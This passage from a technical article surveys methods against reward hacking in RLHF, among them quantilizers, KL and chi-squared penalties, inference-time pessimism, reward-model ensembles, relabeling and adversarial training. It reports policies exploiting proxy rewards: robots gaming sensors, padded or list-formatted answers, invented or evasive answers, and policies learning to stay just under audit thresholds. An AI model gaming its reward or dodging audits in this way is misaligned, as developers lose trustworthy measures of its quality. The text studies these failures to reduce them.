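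Some formulas give a stopping point without repeated judgments, but they require other information. Karwowski and colleagues' geometric rule requires a bound on the angle between the two rewards. The KL budget that Aouad and colleagues derive depends on the number of comparisons and on the share $p$ of responses that suit a prompt. They describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another, so a developer can't simply count it.

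### Quantilizers

A more radical proposal is to stop searching for the best option. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced work by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor on agents called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions $D$, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probability under $D$.

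No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. Let $h(a)$ be the harm from action $a$ that the proxy ignores, and assume that it is never negative. Writing $Q$ for the quantilizer's distribution, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

So an agent that picks from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, whatever the harm is and wherever it occurs. In the example with three kinds of response, $q = 0.1$ gives 99% good responses and 1% exploits, with a true reward of 0.97. With $q = 0.01$, exploits rise to 10% and the true reward falls to 0.70. With $q = 0.001$, every response is an exploit.

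Taylor also proved that when the designer knows only the average harm under $D$, a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward possible for a given limit on worst-case harm. In the worst case, all the harm comes from whichever action the agent has made more likely by the largest factor, so limiting the harm requires capping that factor. The agent gets the most proxy reward under a cap by raising the highest-scoring actions to it and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* argues that this theorem is the important part of the work, since RLHF already keeps policies near a safe starting point.

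Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it can't make any response more than n times as likely. But it gains less proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same bound on harm. The best of 10 draws averages the 91st percentile of proxy reward, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ averages the 95th.

The guarantee depends entirely on the trusted distribution. If people cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.0001$ may cause one every time. Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. An agent that picks from the top 10% six times in a row can make a particular sequence of six actions a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

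Quantilizers answer an old objection to agents that settle for a "good enough" result. Such an agent might build a maximizer, since that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if people rarely do.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer's guarantee also requires that the proxy never underrate anything. Suppose half the actions are worth 10 points more than their proxy score and half are worth 10 less. The errors average zero under $D$, but the top-scoring tenth may consist entirely of overrated actions. In that setting, imitating the trusted distribution gives the best guarantee.

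Carey tested quantilization in three simulated environments, using recordings of human play as the trusted distribution. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the fraction $q$ of recordings with the highest proxy reward. Agents trained by reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three environments. For example, a hopping robot whose proxy rewarded leaning forward leaned and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these agents in every environment, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in video pinball, although pinball was the only environment where the guarantee applied. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four recordings.

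### Penalizing unfamiliar states

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use the trusted policy, which they call the base policy, to define reward hacking as well as to prevent it. They define a reasonable proxy as one that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had.

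In the three-response example, $r$ is 0.94. The policy at $\beta = 0.25$ is reward hacking by this definition, since its true reward of −1.72 is below the starting policy's 0.30. The policy at $\beta = 0.5$ isn't, although it is past the peak and one in eight of its responses is an exploit. The definition usefully rules out proxies that were never sensible, but it is narrower than the usual meaning of the term.

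Their remedy penalizes the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. With $\mu$ for the new policy's measure and $\mu_0$ for the base policy's, both scaled to add up to 1, the divergence is

$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1$$

This divergence follows naturally from the definition. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them $\tilde U$ and $\tilde V$. Since their correlation is $r$, we can write $\tilde U = r\tilde V + e$, where the error $e$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. Therefore

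$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\tilde V] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[\tilde U] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)}\Big)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. In the example, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.18 for the policy at $\beta = 1$, and the actual gain is 0.21. At $\beta = 0.25$, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.07, and the actual loss is 2.02.

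Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximize U minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Their theory gives this multiple as $\sigma_U\sqrt{1-r^2}$ in the units of U, where $\sigma_U$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their framework, notes that this penalty keeps the policy closer to the base when the correlation $r$ is weaker.

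But estimating $r$ requires samples of the true reward, and those samples can miss rare errors. If 1,000 sampled responses in the example contained no exploit, the measured correlation would be exactly 1 and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare behavior more likely much more heavily than KL divergence does. At $\beta = 0.25$, each exploit is about 900 times as likely as it was at the start. Each exploit therefore contributes $\log 900$, or about 7, to the average that defines KL divergence, but about 900 to the average that defines chi-squared divergence.

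Occupancy measures matter because a slight change in actions can lead to very different states. In one experiment, a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same distribution of actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This drift increases a penalty based on occupancy measures much more than one based on actions. Since occupancy measures are hard to calculate, Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and derive the penalty from its output.

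They tested the penalties on the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators Pan and colleagues had used, on RLHF with a larger reward model as the true reward, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

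| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

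Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than its base policy. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions helped most in the glucose and tomato tasks. For a chat model that gives a single response, the two penalties are the same. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. In RLHF, the results for the two divergences differed by 0.13, which is less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. In the COVID task, a KL penalty on the states visited scored −10.24, better than any chi-squared penalty.

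These figures are also a best case, because they come from the penalty strength that worked best for each method. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice does less harm.

### Best-of-n without the decline

Developers can also limit optimization when they select among finished responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how much true reward best-of-n loses compared with a good policy that knows the true reward. Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough, the loss is at most

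$$R\,\frac{C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible reward and $\varepsilon^2$ is the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. The coverage $C$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the good policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the good policy's responses.

The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make inaccurately scored responses up to n times as likely. The mean squared error can therefore rise to $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error to $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. If we ignore the constant and set $R = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.56 at n = 100 and 0.31 at n = 440. At n = 10,000 it is 1.0, which no longer guarantees anything.

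Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, and that even the best choice of $n$ can leave a loss of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ when a better method would lose only about $\varepsilon$. This happens because raising $n$ finds better candidates but also loosens the only limit on exploiting errors.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates these jobs. It samples responses with probability

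$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{U(x,y)-c}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the exact optimum under a chi-squared penalty. The algorithm draws n responses to estimate $c$, then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. For a fixed $\beta$, a larger n only makes the result closer to this distribution, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. The true reward can still fall somewhat on the way, but not below the guaranteed level.

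The weights grow in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.25$, weak responses disappear, good ones rise to 98.9% and exploits rise to only 1.1%. The true reward is 0.97, well above the 0.55 that the best KL penalty achieves. The advantage is this large because the exploit scores much higher than a good response. If it scored 1.1 instead of 3, a KL penalty could do about as well. The choice of $\beta$ still matters. At $\beta = 0.01$, a fifth of the responses would be exploits and the true reward would be 0.39.

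Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and science questions, with Phi-3-Mini as the starting model and four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. Pessimism had the higher average accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest difference was on school mathematics problems with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% and pessimism raised it by 0.9%. The setup favored pessimism, because they used the best $\beta$ for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that the differences would be larger for tasks like writing proofs, where an answer isn't simply right or wrong.

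Another approach keeps the selection method but tunes its strength. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores and finds the strength at which the average true reward stops rising. It needs the true scores only once, for calibration, so a developer could get them from a model that takes too much compute to run on every response.

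HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$ instead of always picking the top one. In one test, the proxy ranked 60,000 responses correctly except for the top 5%, where it reversed the order. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\beta$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

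The algorithm relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as optimization gets stronger. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, but this is false. Suppose responses are worth 1 if their proxy score lies between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then averages 0.90 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. The theorem holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Otherwise a developer should compare the true reward across the whole curve instead of stopping at the first peak.

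### What caution costs

These methods limit optimization using the proxy score and the starting policy's probabilities, which can't distinguish an exploit from an excellent response that the starting policy rarely gives. Suppose the rare response in the example has a true reward of 3 instead of −2. The KL-penalized policies would not change, but their true reward would rise from 0.57 at $\beta = 1$ to 2.81 at $\beta = 0.25$. The stronger penalty, $\beta = 1$, which prevented a very low true reward in the original example, would now prevent most of the improvement.

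The stricter methods also rule out more policies, including useful ones. Suppose the starting policy finds a brilliant proof once in a million attempts, and we want a policy that finds it half the time. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is only 6.2 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. A quantilizer would need $q$ to be two in a million, which raises the bound on its expected harm to 500,000 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

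*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) makes the same objection to keeping policies near a reference. It also reports that training a policy to do well under the worst plausible reward can do more harm than good. A policy trained this way reached a peak true reward of 0.79, as measured by a gold model, while ordinary PPO reached 1.20. In Laidlaw and colleagues' COVID task, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did, possibly because good policies there differ greatly from the base policy. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it achieved about 85%.

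Limits like these work best when the starting policy already does the task fairly well and a bad failure would be worse than a missed improvement. They are less suitable for research or hard programming problems, where the starting policy may almost never give the answers people want. Developers can partly solve this problem by first training the starting policy on trusted examples of such answers. The starting policy then gives them more often, so the optimized policy can also give them more often under the same limit.

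## Building reward models that withstand optimization

Another approach is to reduce the errors in the reward, which the methods in the previous section leave in place. Most attempts begin by looking for responses that the reward model has probably misjudged.

### Ensembles

If several reward models train on the same comparisons with different random seeds, they should agree about familiar responses and make different mistakes on strange ones. A response that one model scores far above the others is therefore suspect. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $U_1, \dots, U_k$ of $k$ models:

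$$\bar U = \frac1k\sum_i U_i, \qquad U_{\min} = \min_i U_i, \qquad U_{\text{var}} = \bar U - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (U_i-\bar U)^2$$

The last rule subtracts the variance of the scores, weighted by $\lambda$. The table applies the rules to made-up scores from five models, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
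| Exploit of one model | 5.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.43 |
| Exploit of all five | 1.8, 1.9, 1.7, 2.0, 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.79 |

The mean ranks the answer that exploits one model above the good answer, while the other two rules rank it below. The answer that exploits all five models ranks first under all three rules.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments with open models. They trained ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance did not lead to overoptimization, but using the mean score did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies reached a final gold score about 30% higher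 than a single reward model did with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

With PPO, these two rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting individual models.

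Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion later that year. They varied the seeds for both fine-tuning and pretraining, in which a network learns from a large body of text before it sees any comparisons. Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

The pretraining seed mattered more. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, and other reward models scored its picks. Models that shared its pretraining measured 89% of the gain it had estimated over a single draw, while models with different pretraining measured only 76%. Models with the same pretraining therefore missed more than half of the overestimate that the others detected. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts features a network has already learned, so copies of one pretrained network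 probably make the same errors.

The next table shows results from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained a dialogue policy against reward models with 220 million parameters. A larger reward model provided the scores, and both ensembles average their members' rewards.

| KL penalty strength | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
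| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds avoided most of the collapse, but their score still fell under the weakest penalty. With larger reward models, their score from this judge did not fall, although a separate language model detected more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that worked on every reward model in an ensemble. In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% to 50%, although labelers had shown no preference for lists, which were about equally common among the answers they chose and those they rejected. In a summarization task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can underestimate it far from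 the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If every member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, 84% remains, and even infinitely many members would leave 80%. Correlated errors also reduce the disagreement between members that a variance penalty relies on. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the policy, which converges to the one favored by the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

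Combining scores also raises a technical problem, because training on comparisons doesn't fix a reward model's zero point. One member might score every answer to a certain prompt 3 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then always come from that member, so the ensemble would act as a single model for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

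Using an ensemble of separate networks takes a lot of compute, particularly if each needs its own pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three output layers and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. But the three outputs share almost all their weights, so they probably share even more errors than separate models do. The gold model was also a larger version of the same language model as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

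In a 2026 comparison by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, ensembles did worse than a single reward model. The gold reward peaked at 0.94 with the mean of five models and at 1.00 with a variance penalty, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO with one model. The ensemble members came from five different pretrained networks, so they should have been diverse, but each was smaller than the single model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about ensembles whose members are as good as the single model, though it suggests that diversity can't make up for weak members.

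### Fresh labels

Relabeling the current policy's outputs, as in the Atari and summarization experiments, trains the reward model on the responses the policy now gives, including any exploits it has found. In the earlier example, optimization raised the share of a bad response from 0.1% to 96%. About 2 in 1,000 random pairs of responses from the starting policy would contain one good and one bad response, compared with about 77 in 1,000 from the optimized policy.

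Nearly all the other pairs from the optimized policy compare two bad responses, and such a comparison can't show that both are worse than a good one. If the labels had been collected when the bad response made up half the output, about 500 of the 1,000 pairs would have been informative. This is a reason to relabel before an exploit dominates the policy's output.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds of relabeling. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. Across runs, they varied which labels the proxy trained on, how they combined the proxies from different rounds, and which weights the policy started from.

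In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed above zero at similar distances, provided the policy had restarted from the supervised model. This was true even when the proxy trained on only the latest 1,000 labels, as many as in the first round, so more labels can't be the only reason for the improvement. Training on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, that proxy had four times as many labels, which probably explains part of its advantage.

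Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far from the labeled responses. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds broadly predicts the diminishing returns, but it assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which was the worst choice here. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable option, although it discards any useful behavior the policy has learned.

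Averaging the scores or weights of proxies from different rounds did not clearly improve on using the latest proxy. With larger proxies, however, taking the mean or minimum of their scores gave results close to those from pooling all the labels.

Developers can also check individual responses during training without retraining the reward model. Wang and colleagues' study of invented and evasive answers also tested random audits. An audited response received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They made the penalty inversely proportional to the probability of an audit.

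Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, which barely improved on no audits at all. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. But in a run of 600 steps with 512 responses per step, a 20% rate would require about 61,000 judgments, close to the number of comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for their entire project. Auditing suspicious responses was no more efficient than auditing at random, and there were early signs that policies learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit.

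### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Relabeling waits for a policy to find an exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a separate policy to look for exploits before the real optimization begins. Let $U_1$ be the reward model under attack and $U_2$ another reward model. The attacking policy maximizes

$$U_1(x,y) - \lambda\,U_2(x,y)$$

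as long as $U_1$ scores the response above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Rewarding disagreement alone could turn up responses that both models like but one likes more. With $\lambda$ above 1, a low score from $U_2$ counts for more than a high score from $U_1$, so the attack favors responses that the second model considers bad.

The method keeps the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each with an above-average response from the starting policy and labels the starting policy's response as better, without asking a person. About 1,000 of these pairs are added to the original data, and a new reward model is trained from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

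These labels are correct only if strong disagreement indicates low quality. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against a gold model. Disagreement correlated with the gold score at only −0.05 among ordinary responses, but at −0.70 among responses from the attacking policy. The assumption is therefore reasonable for the extreme cases the method uses. The weak correlation among ordinary responses is also a reason not to penalize disagreement throughout training, as the variance rule does, because most of the penalty would be noise.

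For every test prompt, the attack found a response that the proxy scored above average and the gold model, used as the judge, scored far below average. A policy trained against the same proxy for three times the optimal number of steps produced such a response for only 1.3% of prompts. The attack therefore finds errors that ordinary training might not reach for a long time, so its success rate overstates the immediate danger.

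Removing those errors still helped, and Bukharin and colleagues report that a policy could then train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This result is much stronger evidence than a higher score on a fixed test set, because it comes from optimizing against the repaired model. But the method can find only errors on which the second model disagrees with the reward model. It could also teach the reward model to reject excellent but unusual responses that the second model misjudges.

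*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model to guide the generation of responses that it scores wrongly, then adds these failures to the training data. A response counts as a failure only if it is clearly good or clearly bad and its score contradicts this. The definition excludes responses whose quality is hard to judge, where labelers are most likely to make mistakes.

### Planning for regret

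Wang, Liu and Blanchet keep the reward model and change how they use its scores to choose a policy. Their method assumes that the errors in the scores for a prompt add up to at most some budget $\delta$. Within that budget, they minimize the worst-case regret, the difference between the reward of the best policy under the same errors and the reward of the chosen policy. A standard robust method would instead maximize the worst-case reward.

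Suppose response A scores 2, response B scores 1.5, and $\delta = 1$.

| Share of A | Share of B | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The standard method splits its responses evenly because, in the worst case, whichever response it gives more often is the overrated one. Minimizing regret still favors A because regret also includes what the policy would lose if A were better than its score suggests. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, minimizing regret never gives a lower true reward than the standard method.

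In training, the method adds a bonus for responses that score well but the policy still rarely gives. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy, since the proxy is likely to be less accurate further away. In an experiment with a 500-million-parameter policy and no KL penalty, the method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO.

This test used real optimization, with five runs per method, but the advantage is modest. Wang, Liu and Blanchet tuned the method using a stronger reward model, and they note that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy moves too far from its starting point. The method also doesn't protect against a large enough error. If an exploit outscores every other response by more than $\delta$, the policy that minimizes worst-case regret gives the exploit every time.

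### Accuracy on benchmarks

Developers usually compare reward models on fixed test sets such as RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. Large differences in this accuracy seem to predict what happens under optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization reward models of three sizes, with average accuracies of 65.8%, 69.3% and 71.4%. They then trained policies against single models of each size and scored the policies with a still larger reward model. With the weakest KL penalty, the average scores were −1.78, 1.43 and 1.73, respectively. For the least accurate size, the strongest penalty gave a better score of −0.97.

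Wang, Liu and Blanchet found a similar pattern with three proxies that agreed with their gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs. Overoptimization was most visible with the least accurate proxy, while all the training methods gave similar results with the most accurate one. In both studies, the reward models that differed in accuracy also differed in size or training, so accuracy may not have been the cause.

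Accuracy is much less informative when reward models score similarly on it. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 summarization models with 3 billion parameters differed little in accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two of them with different pretraining each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 26% of the time. The two proxies that led policies to invent details or evade questions also had equal accuracy.

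A high rank on a benchmark doesn't guarantee robustness either. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the top reward models on RewardBench, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, and succeeded more than 80% of the time. The models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Like the rare exploits discussed earlier, these errors would hardly show up on an ordinary test set.

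A benchmark can rule out a poor reward model, but it can't show that one that scores well will withstand optimization. To test that, developers have to optimize a policy against the reward model and have people or a stronger model judge the results, which takes far more resources than running a benchmark.

### Errors that the labelers share

The exploits in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue task came from errors in the reward models, since the labelers had not favored lists. Fresh labels could correct such errors. But if the labelers themselves prefer a confident made-up answer to an admission of ignorance, every reward model that accurately learns their preferences will score the made-up answer higher. The members of an ensemble will agree, so an attack that looks for disagreement will find nothing. Relabeling will repeat the mistake, as it would have for the robot hand that only seemed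 to grasp an object. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that policies and evaluators that repeatedly adapt to each other can end up with shared blind spots.

Gold-model experiments can't measure errors in the human labelers' judgments. Correcting these errors requires evidence or time that the labelers didn't have, such as another camera angle, the full text of a story, or enough time to check whether a law exists.
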